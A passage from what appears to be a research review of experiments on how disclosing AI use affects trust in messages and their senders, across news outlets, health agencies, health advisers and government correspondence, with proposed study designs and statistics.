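- **People then think less of the sender.** Ratings of the sender have to fall when researchers add a label at random. To show that readers are not simply judging the sender by a text they now like less, the sender's rating should fall even where the text's rating holds up, or readers should mark down a later, unlabelled message from the same sender.

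Evidence that people distrust AI is easy to find, though not everyone distrusts it. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon asked 1,483 Americans how well AI writes news articles compared with people. About 40% said worse, 33% about the same and 11% better.

### People and firms that disclose

Most of the evidence on the third step comes from Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants. The basic design compared someone who disclosed using AI for a task with someone who did not. The tasks included writing emails and application letters, estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements. Participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Glessmer (2025), an academic who blogs about teaching, describes one experiment in which students had less trust in a teacher who admitted grading a test with AI than in one who had used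 a teaching assistant or one who gave no information.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports three of the falls in trust: 16% for a professor who used AI for grading, 18% for firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and 20% for graphic designers. Converting these percentages into SD units would require the spread of the answers, but a later experiment by the same researchers, Schilke and Reimann, offers a rough guide. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants also learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 among the others, a fall of 15% or 0.46 SD.

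If answers in the earlier experiments were about as spread out, drops of 16% to 20% would be around half an SD, more than twice the typical label penalty for a message. This is a very rough guide because the interval around the 0.46 runs from about 0.05 to 0.87, and because people particularly want a human to write a dismissal letter.

Most of the senders in the 13 experiments were individuals. In *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann list team leaders, educators, analysts and creative workers, and name investment funds as an example of an organisation. Glessmer reports that in a marketing experiment, trust fell in the brand as well as in the person who made the content, so distrust can reach an organisation. But an investor reading about an unfamiliar fund has little other information about it, whereas most Americans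 had an opinion of the CDC long before it used AI.

Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowers trust and that being exposed for it lowers trust more. The CDC experiment matches only half of this finding. The agency's trustworthiness rating fell after its AI use was exposed but did not change when the posts carried an AI label.

### A news outlet and a chocolate company

Toff and Simon tested reactions to an organisation and to its message separately. Each participant read one of three news stories, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. A start-up's software had generated all three, and the byline named an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Some participants saw a label disclosing that the outlet had used AI to generate the story. The researchers independently varied whether the story ended with a list of its sources.

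| What participants rated | No label | AI label | Change in SD units (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the outlet (0–10) | 5.9 | 5.5 | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |
| Accuracy of the article (four-point scale) | 2.06 | 2.03 | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) |
| Fairness of the article (index of four items) | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.07) |

The intervals are calculated from the reported averages, spreads and test statistic, assuming that half the participants saw a label. The interval for accuracy excludes a fall as large as the one in the outlet's rating. The label lowered readers' ratings of Intelligent Press but did not detectably lower their ratings of what it had published, so a lower opinion of the text cannot explain most of the outlet's loss. This is the clearest evidence that a label can directly affect readers' opinion of the sender.

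Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered perceived accuracy, as did Wang and colleagues, but neither team asked about an outlet the way Toff and Simon did. Toff and Simon detected no drop in perceived accuracy. Their four-point scale may have been too coarse to pick up a small drop, although their sample was large enough to rule out a moderate one.

Trust fell mainly among people who generally trust the news and people who know how journalists work. Participants who did not trust the news at all rated the outlet the same with or without a label. Toff and Simon had expected sceptics to prefer AI to journalists, but found no sign of that. Sceptics' trust may also have been too low to fall much further. If the pattern holds for health agencies, disclosure would reduce trust most among the people who currently follow their advice.

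In a Trusting News survey of readers of real newsrooms, by contrast, people who already distrusted the news were more likely to report that a label had lowered their trust. The survey asked people to describe their own reactions, so those with a grievance against the media could use their answers to express it. Toff and Simon compared randomly assigned groups, so their result is better evidence of the label's effect.

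Nobody had heard of Intelligent Press, so the label was one of the few things readers knew about it, which probably enlarged the label's effect. Similarly, in the two Trusting News experiments, only the invented outlet lost a significant amount of trust, though the AI's tasks also differed. The name "Intelligent Press" may have reduced the label's effect by hinting at AI to everyone. Among unlabelled participants who left a comment, 18.6% mentioned AI.

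*Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Alhammad, Etheridge and Piercy with 447 journalism and communication students at an American university. The students read that bars from the fictional Chunky Chocolate Company had made customers ill after an employee tampered with them. Each student then read an informational, sympathetic or apologetic press release from the company, credited either to a spokesman, Chris Smith, or to an AI system. Each type of release had the same wording under both names.

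On seven-point scales, the company's reputation averaged 4.84 when the spokesman was the author and 4.49 when the AI was. The message's credibility fell from 4.82 to 4.38, and the author's from 4.40 to 4.11. Whether the company apologised, sympathised or just gave the facts made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

Reputation fell by 0.35 points, about 6% of the scale. This is evidence that an AI byline can hurt the organisation behind it, but the comparison was with a named human, and earlier experiments suggest that naming a human has a positive effect of its own. Students training for jobs in communication may also resent a machine that does that work. Since the message's rating fell too, the students could have judged the company by its press release, which is a different mechanism from the one Toff and Simon found.

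### What people do about it

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site where academics write. Participants saw either the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit, or a closely matched image made with OpenAI's DALL·E, with or without a label. The study measured their opinions and whether they chose to sign up for the site's free weekly newsletter.

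| Image | Asked for the newsletter | Later believed the image was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph, credited | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, labelled | 37.2% | 51.6% |

None of the differences in sign-ups is significant. Sign-ups were 2.1 percentage points lower with the labelled AI image than with the credited photograph. If the four groups were equal in size, the confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of about 7 points, almost a fifth of the newsletter's sign-ups, to a gain of about 3. It excludes a fall of 9 points, the equivalent here of the 0.19 SD drop that Toff and Simon found.

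The effect on stated opinion was a little larger. Participants who saw the labelled AI image rated The Conversation's quality (an average of accuracy, trustworthiness and overall quality) significantly lower than those who saw the credited photograph. No other comparison between the groups showed a clear difference in quality ratings.

The last column of the table explains much of the weak response. Only about half the people who saw the labelled AI image said afterwards that it was AI-generated, while more than four in ten said the same of the real photograph. People who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, whichever image they had seen. If that belief caused the difference, the labelled AI image would reduce sign-ups by only about 0.9 points, because it raised the share of believers by 8.7 points over the credited photograph.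 An experiment would need more than 40,000 people in each group to detect that drop reliably.

The 10-point gap is weak evidence that believing the image was AI-made reduced sign-ups. Adena and colleagues asked about the image after people had decided whether to sign up, and belief was not randomly assigned. Someone who found the article dull or slanted could have turned down the newsletter and then guessed that the image was fake. The researchers also ran an analysis that used only the differences in belief produced by random assignment. In that analysis, believing the image was AI-made significantly lowered the outlet's rated quality, but the estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to show whether there was an effect.

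Behaviour towards an outlet might also differ from stated trust for other reasons. A question about trustworthiness makes people think about trustworthiness, whereas a newsletter offer makes them think about whether they want to read it. When participants explained their decision, 47% mentioned curiosity or novelty and 1.8% mentioned trust or credibility. A yes-or-no choice also hides small changes in trust, because a keen reader whose trust slips from 8 to 7.6 still signs up, and only people who are nearly undecided switch. Finally, the newsletter was free, so a reader with doubts about the outlet had little to lose by signing up.

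Some evidence suggests that disclosing AI use can change behaviour even when little is at stake. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, a marketing trade press article, disclosure in advertisements cut the share of people who clicked on them by 2.23 percentage points. In the small experiment by Prajod and colleagues, subscriptions also fell after a detailed disclosure. Following medical advice is a less casual choice than clicking on an advertisement or subscribing, and doubts about the sender might affect it more.

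### Contagion, low effort or a broken norm

A label could lower trust in the sender for at least three reasons, which make different predictions and have different consequences for an agency. The first is contagion, in which dislike of AI spreads to anyone associated with it. The second is inferred low effort, in which readers conclude that the sender cut corners. The third is a broken norm, in which readers think the sender used AI for work that people should do.

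| What researchers could test | Contagion | Low effort | Broken norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the sender with an AI working alone | Sender trusted at least as much as the AI | Sender may be trusted less than the AI | Sender may be trusted less than the AI |
| Change the stated reason for using AI | Same loss | Saving money is worst | An acceptable reason reduces the loss |
| Limit the AI to a small task, such as proofreading | Some loss remains | Loss nearly disappears | Loss remains if people object to any use |
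| Test people who think AI is accurate | Smaller loss | Little change | Little change |
| Repeat the test once AI use is routine | Same loss, unless people come to trust AI | Same loss | Smaller loss |

In its simplest form, contagion works like an average. Suppose people rate a sender's trustworthiness at 6 and an AI's at 4, and that learning of the AI's role gives the AI's rating a weight of 0.3 in their judgement. The sender's new rating is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4, or 5.4. No weight can bring it below 4. But in the passage that Glessmer quotes, Schilke and Reimann report that people trusted a person who disclosed AI use "even less than an autonomous AI agent performing the same task". Averaging can't explain that, so something about the person's conduct must matter too.

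Contagion may still contribute. The loss was smaller among people with a positive attitude to technology and among those who saw AI as accurate, which is what we would expect if people's view of AI affects their view of the sender. In the newsletter experiment, participants who recognised the AI image also tended to trust the researchers less, even though the researchers had presented themselves only as people running a survey. That looks like distrust spreading by association, but it again compares people who differed in what they believed.

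Research on advertising supports the low-effort explanation. In the research that MediaCat describes, people judged advertisements that disclosed AI use to be low-effort and assumed that the products were poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the advertisement stressed machine efficiency. Toff and Simon's finding that source lists reduced the penalty also fits this explanation, perhaps because a list shows that the article drew on real reporting.

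Effort alone does not easily explain another of Schilke and Reimann's results. They tried softer disclosures, such as that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it, and Ober reports that trust fell every time. Proofreading with AI saves little labour, so a reader who cared only about effort should barely react. However, Ober does not give the size of these falls, and they may have been smaller than those after other disclosures.

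One experiment suggests that AI writing does not in itself make a sender seem careless, and that the loss of trust begins when people learn about the AI. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 802 British readers 20 pence each in real money, and the readers could send any of it to the writer of a paragraph about politics. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the writer decided how much to return. Readers who did not know about any AI sent an average of 1.56 pence more to writers who had used it. The writers were private individuals, not institutions.

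Schilke and Reimann favour the explanation that AI use breaks a norm. They call this a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people no longer see the conduct as proper for its setting. They argue that breaking the rules loses much more trust than following them earns. Their 2026 paper divides legitimacy into three perceptions: typicality (whether the conduct seems normal for the job), commitment (whether the person seems dedicated to the work) and authenticity (whether the person seems sincere). On their account, people first see AI use as unusual, which makes them look harder at the sender's dedication and sincerity, and trust falls as a result.

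The researchers looked for these concerns by asking 130 Americans about a human resources manager who disclosed using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six thought her disclosure raised a problem of social appropriateness and explained what was wrong. Concerns about typicality, commitment and authenticity each dominated the answers to the matching question. This is less informative than it sounds, because the questions contained the concepts. To draw out typicality, the researchers asked how the manager might violate what people see as "common practice", and to draw out authenticity, they defined moral conduct as right and "sincere". They used ChatGPT to score the answers and checked its work themselves.

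The dismissal-letter experiment is a better test. Disclosure lowered the managing director's ratings for typicality, commitment and authenticity, and the statistical pattern matched the proposed sequence. But the researchers measured these perceptions without manipulating them, so they acknowledge that the order is uncertain. When they entered all three at once, typicality had almost no link to trust (0.02, p = 0.71). They interpret this as typicality affecting trust through commitment and authenticity. The result would fit just as well if people distrusted the director because he seemed lazy and insincere, and the novelty of using AI did not matter.

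The explanations also overlap on commitment, which Schilke and Reimann define partly by effort. Low effort may be the main reason AI use breaks the norm, rather than a competing explanation. The distinction is still useful to an agency, because objections to AI as unusual should fade as it becomes common, while objections that it suggests nobody took care could persist for as long as readers see AI as a shortcut.

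The experiment that best separates contagion from the other two used news organisations as the senders. In *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, Li and Lu (2026) showed 1,171 people news with real photographs or AI-generated images and varied the explanation for the images. People reacted more favourably when the outlet said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it had done so to save money or gave only a simple disclaimer. Contagion alone predicts no difference, because the AI was the same in each case. Yet AI images lowered trust in the organisation compared with real photographs, whatever the explanation. Some of that loss could come from contagion, or from a norm that news pictures should show what happened, which has no obvious equivalent in a leaflet about flu.

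The evidence is consistent with distrust that comes partly from the sender's contact with AI but more from the sender seeming careless or improper. This conclusion is firmer for individuals than for institutions. Students expect a teacher to grade their work personally, so a teacher who grades with AI violates that expectation. Few people imagine that a particular official at a health agency writes each post, so they may instead expect experts to vouch for the facts, which an agency can still ensure when it uses AI.

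### Repeated messages

Nearly all these results come from ratings collected minutes after a single encounter. In the studies by Toff and Simon and by Adena and colleagues, and in the chocolate-company experiment, each participant saw one article or press release. Schilke and Reimann (2026) acknowledge that they studied trust in people participants did not know, and that their findings may not extend to established relationships.

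An agency publishes continually, and the damage from AI labels could accumulate or stop after the first post. If each labelled post took 0.05 points off a seven-point rating of the agency and nothing restored them, twenty posts would lower the rating by a full point. If readers learn only that the agency uses AI, the first post would lower it by 0.05 points and the other nineteen would have no further effect. An experiment with one message would find a 0.05-point drop in both cases.

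Schilke and Reimann expect the loss of trust to shrink as AI use becomes normal. Their earlier data give that prediction little support so far, since people who were familiar with AI or frequently used it lost as much trust as everyone else. But being familiar with AI differs from considering its use normal in a profession, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day may still expect a doctor or a teacher not to.

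Testing this would take a study that follows the same people for several weeks while they receive messages from one real agency. One group would see an AI label on every message, another on only the first, and a third on none. If the researchers then sent everyone an unlabelled warning, differences between the groups in how many people believed it would show whether distrust had spread from the AI to the agency.

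## Does trust in the institution protect the message?

Trust could also carry over from the agency to the text. People who believe that a health agency checks everything it publishes may accept a leaflet that AI drafted, because they rely on the agency rather than the writer. But disclosure may reduce belief more among people who trust the agency. Someone who trusts it because doctors work there may feel let down on learning that ChatGPT wrote its advice, while someone who never trusted it had little belief in its advice to begin with.

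Some theory suggests that trust in the institution protects the message. In the model behind their newsletter experiment, Adena and colleagues assume that readers who recognise AI use treat it as a bad sign about the outlet's quality and combine it with what they already believe. In a model like that, one bad sign matters less to a reader who has had years of good experience with the outlet. Toff and Simon similarly argue that people rely most on mental shortcuts when they do not know a source. But familiarity may not help if the label contradicts the reason people trusted the sender.

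### The test as an equation

Researchers can test both possibilities with one equation:

belief = a + b × label + c × trust + d × (label × trust)

Label is 1 if the message carries an AI label and 0 if not. Trust is the reader's trust in the sender before seeing the message. The number a is belief in the unlabelled message among readers with no trust, and b is the label's effect on those readers. The number c is how much belief in the unlabelled message rises with each point of trust.

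The label's effect on a reader is b + d × trust, so d measures how much the effect changes with each point of trust. If the label lowers belief, a positive d means that the loss shrinks as trust grows, so trust protects the message, while a negative d means that trusted senders lose more. Statisticians call d an interaction and trust a moderator of the label's effect.

Suppose readers rate their trust in an agency from 0 to 10 and their belief in its flu advice from 1 to 7, with a = 3 and c = 0.3.

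| Reader's trust in the agency | Belief, no label | Belief, AI label, if trust protects (b = −0.6, d = +0.05) | Belief, AI label, if trusted senders lose more (b = −0.1, d = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

If trust protects the message, the label lowers the distrustful reader's belief by 0.5 points and the trusting reader's by 0.2. If trusted senders lose more, the drops are 0.2 for the distrustful reader and 0.5 for the trusting reader. The average drop is 0.35 points either way, so an experiment that reports only the average does not show which case holds. In both cases the trusting reader believes the labelled post more than the distrustful reader does. That difference comes mostly from c, so it is not evidence of protection.

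The rating scale can also produce a negative d, as it may have done in Toff and Simon's experiment, where the sceptics' trust started too low on the scale to fall much.

### Flu vaccination arguments in Germany

*ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?* (Beckmann, Link and Bachl, 2025) reports two studies of arguments for the flu vaccine. In the first, 294 Germans rated eight short arguments without knowing who wrote them. ChatGPT had written four, and the other four came from German health institutions, including the Standing Committee on Vaccination (STIKO), which issues the country's vaccination recommendations.

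On five-point scales, the experts' arguments averaged 3.59 for strength and 3.81 for correctness, compared with 3.35 and 3.68 for ChatGPT's. Both gaps were significant, but the correctness gap came largely from one pair of arguments, about reducing a person's own risk, where the experts scored 3.99 and ChatGPT 3.44. Across the other three pairs, average correctness was almost the same (3.75 for the experts and 3.76 for ChatGPT). Karinshak and colleagues had found that GPT-3's vaccination messages beat the CDC's, but they tested only GPT-3's good messages. Beckmann and colleagues asked ChatGPT ordinary questions, such as why to get vaccinated, and picked at random from its answers.

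In the second study, 1,029 people read the experts' argument about personal risk with one of four credits underneath: ChatGPT, STIKO, "STIKO with ChatGPT", or none. A short note explained that the credit named the author. The grid below shows the average correctness rating for each credit.

| Perceived correctness (1–5) | STIKO not named | STIKO named | Gain from STIKO's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT not named | 3.83 | 4.13 | +0.30 |
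| ChatGPT named | 3.59 | 3.70 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Loss from ChatGPT's name | −0.24 | −0.43 | |

Naming ChatGPT lowered the score of the committee's text by 0.43 points and that of the anonymous text by 0.24. The committee's drop was 0.19 points larger, the opposite of what a protective effect would produce. However, the 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 0.40 points larger to 0.02 points smaller, so it narrowly includes zero. For argument strength, the drops were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.23.

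The grid is an imperfect test because ChatGPT was the sole author in one case and a partner in the other. A partner should do less damage than a sole author, yet the committee lost at least as much. Beckmann and colleagues also cite research by Reis and colleagues in which people rated medical advice as less reliable when a physician had worked with AI than when the physician had worked alone.

The committee's loss of 0.43 points is about half an SD, more than twice the drop for labelled CDC posts. The researchers excluded 130 people who could not correctly name the source afterwards, so the result applies to attentive readers. The loss may also be larger because the committee's name alone implies expert authorship more strongly than an ordinary agency post does.

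Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether three kinds of trust changed the effect of the credits. On five-point scales, participants' trust averaged 2.32 for AI, 3.62 for the committee and 4.19 for science.

- **Trust in AI** made no detectable difference to the gap between the ChatGPT credit and any other. An appetite for new technology made none either. About half the participants had never used a tool such as ChatGPT and most had little trust in AI, which left little variation to detect.
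- **Trust in science** widened the gap between the committee's credit and ChatGPT's, for both strength and correctness.
- **Trust in the committee** did the same. Each extra point widened the gap by about 0.20 points for strength and 0.16 for correctness.

These results compare the committee and ChatGPT as separate authors, so the gap grows with trust because people who trust the committee give its name more weight. They do not show that a trusted institution loses more by using AI. An agency deciding whether to use AI needs to know how trust changes the gap between "STIKO" and "STIKO with ChatGPT".

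The published figures allow a rough estimate of d. Each point of trust in the committee also widened the gap between the joint credit and ChatGPT's, by about 0.20 points for strength and 0.12 for correctness. Subtracting the committee's own figures gives a d of about zero for strength and −0.04 for correctness, with intervals of roughly 0.13 on either side. On this estimate, naming ChatGPT lowered the committee's ratings about as much among people who trusted the committee as among people who did not. But the intervals are wide enough that the drop in correctness ratings could differ by as much as half a point between a reader whose trust is 2 and one whose trust is 5.

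Participants were also older and better educated than most Germans, and they read only one argument about one vaccine.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

People who doubt doctors may react to AI differently from people who rely on them. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, studied 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Each participant read three conversations in which someone asked for health advice: whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to an emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze eggs for a later pregnancy. Depending on the participant, the adviser was a registered nurse answering through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" that the researchers described as custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

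| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should take the advice (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The first two rows cover the cholesterol and chest discomfort conversations. The human nurse scored significantly higher than both AI sources on every measure. The scores of the AI described as medically trained did not differ significantly from those of the other AI, so an agency may gain little by telling readers that it used a specialised system.

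The source mattered less as questions came closer to action. Participants rated the human nurse 0.58 SD more competent than the AI nurse. If answers were about as spread out as in the egg-freezing conversation, the gap was roughly 0.33 SD for the credibility of the advice and 0.2 SD for whether to follow it.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants read advice that matched common sense, and others read accurate but surprising advice, such as eating full-fat dairy while cutting carbohydrates. Surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility, close to the gap between the human nurse and the AI sources. Surprise also lowered ratings of whether the patient should follow the advice by 0.28 points, nearly twice as much as an AI source did. This effect was larger for chest discomfort than for cholesterol. Surprise had a similar effect for all three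 sources, so the human nurse's greater credibility did not make people more open to surprising advice.

Landrum and colleagues also measured medical scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18). They rated the human nurse as slightly less competent, but that correlation was not significant on its own (r = −0.08, p = 0.10).

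Most sceptics thought the human nurse was more competent than the AI nurse, but by a smaller margin than less sceptical people did. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap was 0.56 SD for a person of average scepticism and shrank by 0.22 SD for each extra SD of scepticism. At that rate, it would disappear about 2.5 SDs above the average, a level that fewer than one person in 100 would reach if scepticism followed a bell curve.

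This fits the idea that the penalty for AI is greatest among people who trust the humans it replaces. But the analysis was exploratory, and a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. Sceptics did not think better of ChatGPT (r = −0.04), so they were not simply favouring machines over doctors. Landrum and colleagues suggest that sceptics may see AI as more neutral than medical institutions, but if so, they should have thought better of ChatGPT too.

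### A trusted newspaper among AI fakes

Trust in an institution might also become more valuable as AI spreads, because people need sources they can rely on when they cannot tell what is real. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned picture quizzes. One showed pairs of pictures and asked which was AI-generated. The other showed similar pictures and asked where they were taken. Participants got 28% of the AI questions right and 88% of the location questions.

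The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 SD and lowered trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about. Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by only 0.019 points on a scale from 0 to 3. That is less than 1% of its rating, compared with about 6% for Instagram and about 12% for X.

Yet in the three days after the quiz, people who had taken the AI version visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more often than the comparison group. Campante and colleagues also found that, after five months, the share still subscribing was 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI group (interval 0.3 to 2.1), which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

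The researchers explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and AI makes every source less reliable, but affects trustworthy sources less than the rest. For example, suppose one story in 100 is wrong in a good newspaper and five in 100 on a social network. AI fakes add ten wrong stories per 100 on the network but only two in the newspaper, because its editors catch the others. The newspaper now has three wrong stories per 100, so readers have reason to trust it less. But the network has 15, so the newspaper's advantage has grown from four stories to twelve, and readers have more reason to read it.

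The extra visits faded within about two weeks. A February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people detected no effect on concern or trust. Subscribers who volunteer for a newspaper's quiz are probably among its most loyal readers.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about disclosure is that the quiz was about AI fakes in general, not the newspaper's own use of AI. The newspaper's slogan, as Campante and colleagues quote it, is "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." A newspaper that presents itself as the alternative to AI benefits when people worry about fakes, but its readers might be unusually disappointed by an AI label on its own articles. The experiment shows that stated trust can fall slightly while use rises, so a health agency should not assume that a lower trust rating means fewer people will consult it.

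### AI as a rival and AI as a tool

An AI's judgement may influence people more evenly across political groups than an institution's does. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 people rated 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline's accuracy, and others saw a rating from Ground News, a service that classifies news by political leaning. Despite the title, the Ground News ratings raised average perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did. But ChatGPT's verdicts worked about equally well across political groups, while Ground News had less influence on conservatives and on readers whose politics a headline opposed. The two signals also gave different information, and a verdict on accuracy bears more directly on belief than a rating of political leaning does.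 ChatGPT was judging the headlines, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would react if it had written them.

Hoq and colleagues and Landrum and colleagues both compared AI with people or institutions as competing sources, as did Beckmann and colleagues in most of their comparisons. Such comparisons can't show how readers will respond when a health agency uses AI to draft its own messages. Someone might trust the vaccination committee far more than ChatGPT and still be content for the committee to use it, because they expect its doctors to catch mistakes. Someone else with the same opinions of both might feel that the committee had handed over its job.

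Experiments in which an institution does use AI mostly leave out trust in the sender. Long and colleagues tested only the CDC and had people rate it after seeing the labels, so those ratings cannot serve as the trust term in the equation. Adena and colleagues also used a single real outlet. Toff and Simon invented their outlet, so their measure of prior trust concerned the news in general.

Merle and colleagues varied the sender between Reuters and a marketing company's blog. Reuters scored higher for source credibility, and the wording of the label made no difference to that rating. But every version carried a label, so the experiment could not show how much credibility, if any, either sender loses by adding one. Participants also viewed the two senders about equally before reading, with average attitudes of 62 out of 100 for Reuters and 64 for the marketing company.

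A decisive experiment would keep one accurate health message constant and vary two things at random:

- **The sender.** Half the participants would see the message from an agency that most people trust, and half from a real organisation that fewer people trust.
- **The label.** Half of each group would see no label, and half would read that the organisation had drafted the message with AI and that its staff had checked it.

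The researchers would measure each person's trust in the sender about a week earlier, so that neither the label nor the questions could influence the answer. Measuring trust would not be enough alone, because people who trust a health agency also differ from others in age, politics and education, any of which could change how they react to AI. To separate trust from these traits, the researchers could also raise trust in a randomly chosen group, for instance by showing them a true account of the agency's record in past outbreaks.

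The experiment should measure belief in the message, any change in the reader's own view, and trust in the sender afterwards. These could change differently. For example, readers might still believe a leaflet because it carries a trusted agency's name, but trust the agency a little less afterwards.

The study would also need to be large. Suppose a label lowers belief in the less trusted sender's message by 0.2 SD, a typical drop, and lowers belief in the more trusted sender's message by half as much. Detecting that 0.1 SD difference with 80% probability would take about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or about 12,500 in total. If trust removed the drop entirely, about 780 people per group would be enough. Beckmann and colleagues had about 260 per group, and Merle and colleagues about 70.

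## Do the findings hold for government messages?

In experiments on AI labels, most messages have come from news outlets, health bodies or no named sender. Governments also write tax demands, flood warnings, planning reports and replies to complaints about dangerous junctions. The CDC's posts are government messages, but they resemble health news because they offer general advice that readers are free to ignore.

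People who dislike a government's use of AI can't switch to another tax office the way newspaper readers can cancel a subscription, so a label that damages trust in a government may leave people feeling powerless instead of driving them away. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in Britain descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services run by staff or with AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that stressed that the AI was hard to assess, replace or challenge sharply lowered both.

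Those descriptions concerned AI that carries out official tasks, not AI that writes letters, but readers may not separate the two. People tend to take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did all the work, so a benefits letter with that label could lead readers to think that AI had also refused their claim. A headline cannot cause this confusion because it doesn't announce a decision about its reader.

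The effect of disclosure also depends on urgency and personal contact. People warned to leave home within minutes have little time to consider who wrote the warning. A reply to a citizen's letter is also a sign that somebody read it, and an AI label can cast doubt on that even if the reply is accurate.

### Legislators' answers to constituents

Each US House member represents about 747,000 people, according to *Conversing with Congress* (2023), an article from the research centre The GovLab. A handful of staff handle each member's mail. In written testimony to the House, Neblo (2025) argued that newsletters, social media posts and automated responses do not satisfy constituents. So for many letters, the realistic alternative to an AI-drafted reply is a standard reply.

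Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch compared these options in a 2023 paper, *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?*, using GPT-3. As The GovLab describes their first experiment, each participant read four replies and responded to the statement "the legislator can be trusted". Three of the replies involved AI:

- A person wrote the reply with AI support.
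- AI generated the reply under strong human oversight.
- AI generated the reply on its own.

The fourth was either an ordinary reply written by a person or a generic form letter. The researchers told only some participants when AI had drafted a reply.

The form letter earned little trust, and all the AI-assisted replies earned more, especially those with human involvement. The GovLab's account does not report the size of these differences or separate participants who knew about the AI from those who did not. It therefore supports the claim that a tailored AI reply can earn more trust than a form letter, but it does not show how much disclosure reduces that advantage. The design may also have widened the gap, since participants who read the form letter beside three tailored replies could easily see how little it answered, while a real constituent gets only one reply.

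The second experiment compared relevant, responsive AI replies with irrelevant ones, because language models at the time often produced poor text. Current models do so much less often, so the comparison matters less for an office choosing a system now.

AI can look harmful or helpful depending on what it is compared with. Suppose people rate their trust in a legislator at 5.0 out of 7 after a personal reply, 4.6 after a disclosed and checked AI reply, and 3.5 after a form letter. The AI reply scores 0.4 points below the personal one. But if staff can answer only 200 of every 1,000 letters personally and send form letters to the rest, average trust is 3.8, and replacing the form letters with AI replies would raise it to about 4.7. Most news experiments lack this comparison because they test whether a label lowers belief in one fixed text, without considering whether readers would otherwise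 have received a worse one.

Human oversight uses some of the time that AI saves. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023), people who wrote replies with AI suggestions one sentence at a time felt more in control of the text than those given whole drafts, but they took longer. An office under pressure would probably prefer whole drafts, which leave less of the writing to a person. Stanford HAI's summary of a talk by Kreps on her experiments nevertheless stresses disclosure, transparency and human accountability.

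### Officials' replies in China

*Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens* (Zhang and Nie, 2026) provides figures for replies that officials wrote and AI then reworded. The study used 20 real exchanges from the Local Leaders Message Board, a Chinese website where local officials answer people's complaints, questions and suggestions in writing. GPT-4o rewrote the officials' answers to make them clearer, politer and more empathetic.

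Each of 220 citizens read six exchanges, three with the original answer and three with a reworded one, and rated the answers on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher the reworded answers scored, after adjustment for traits such as age and education.

| What citizens rated | Gain from AI rewording (five-point scale) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | +0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
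| Satisfaction with the content | +0.28 | 0.18 to 0.38 |
| Empathy | +0.27 | 0.16 to 0.39 |
| Contribution to trust in government | +0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 |
| Feeling heard | +0.24 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Clarity | +0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |

The participants did not know that AI had modified any of the answers, so the experiment measures the effect of AI-written text without a label, unlike most experiments on disclosure. Zhang and Nie say that knowing about the AI could change people's perceptions and that future research should test disclosure.

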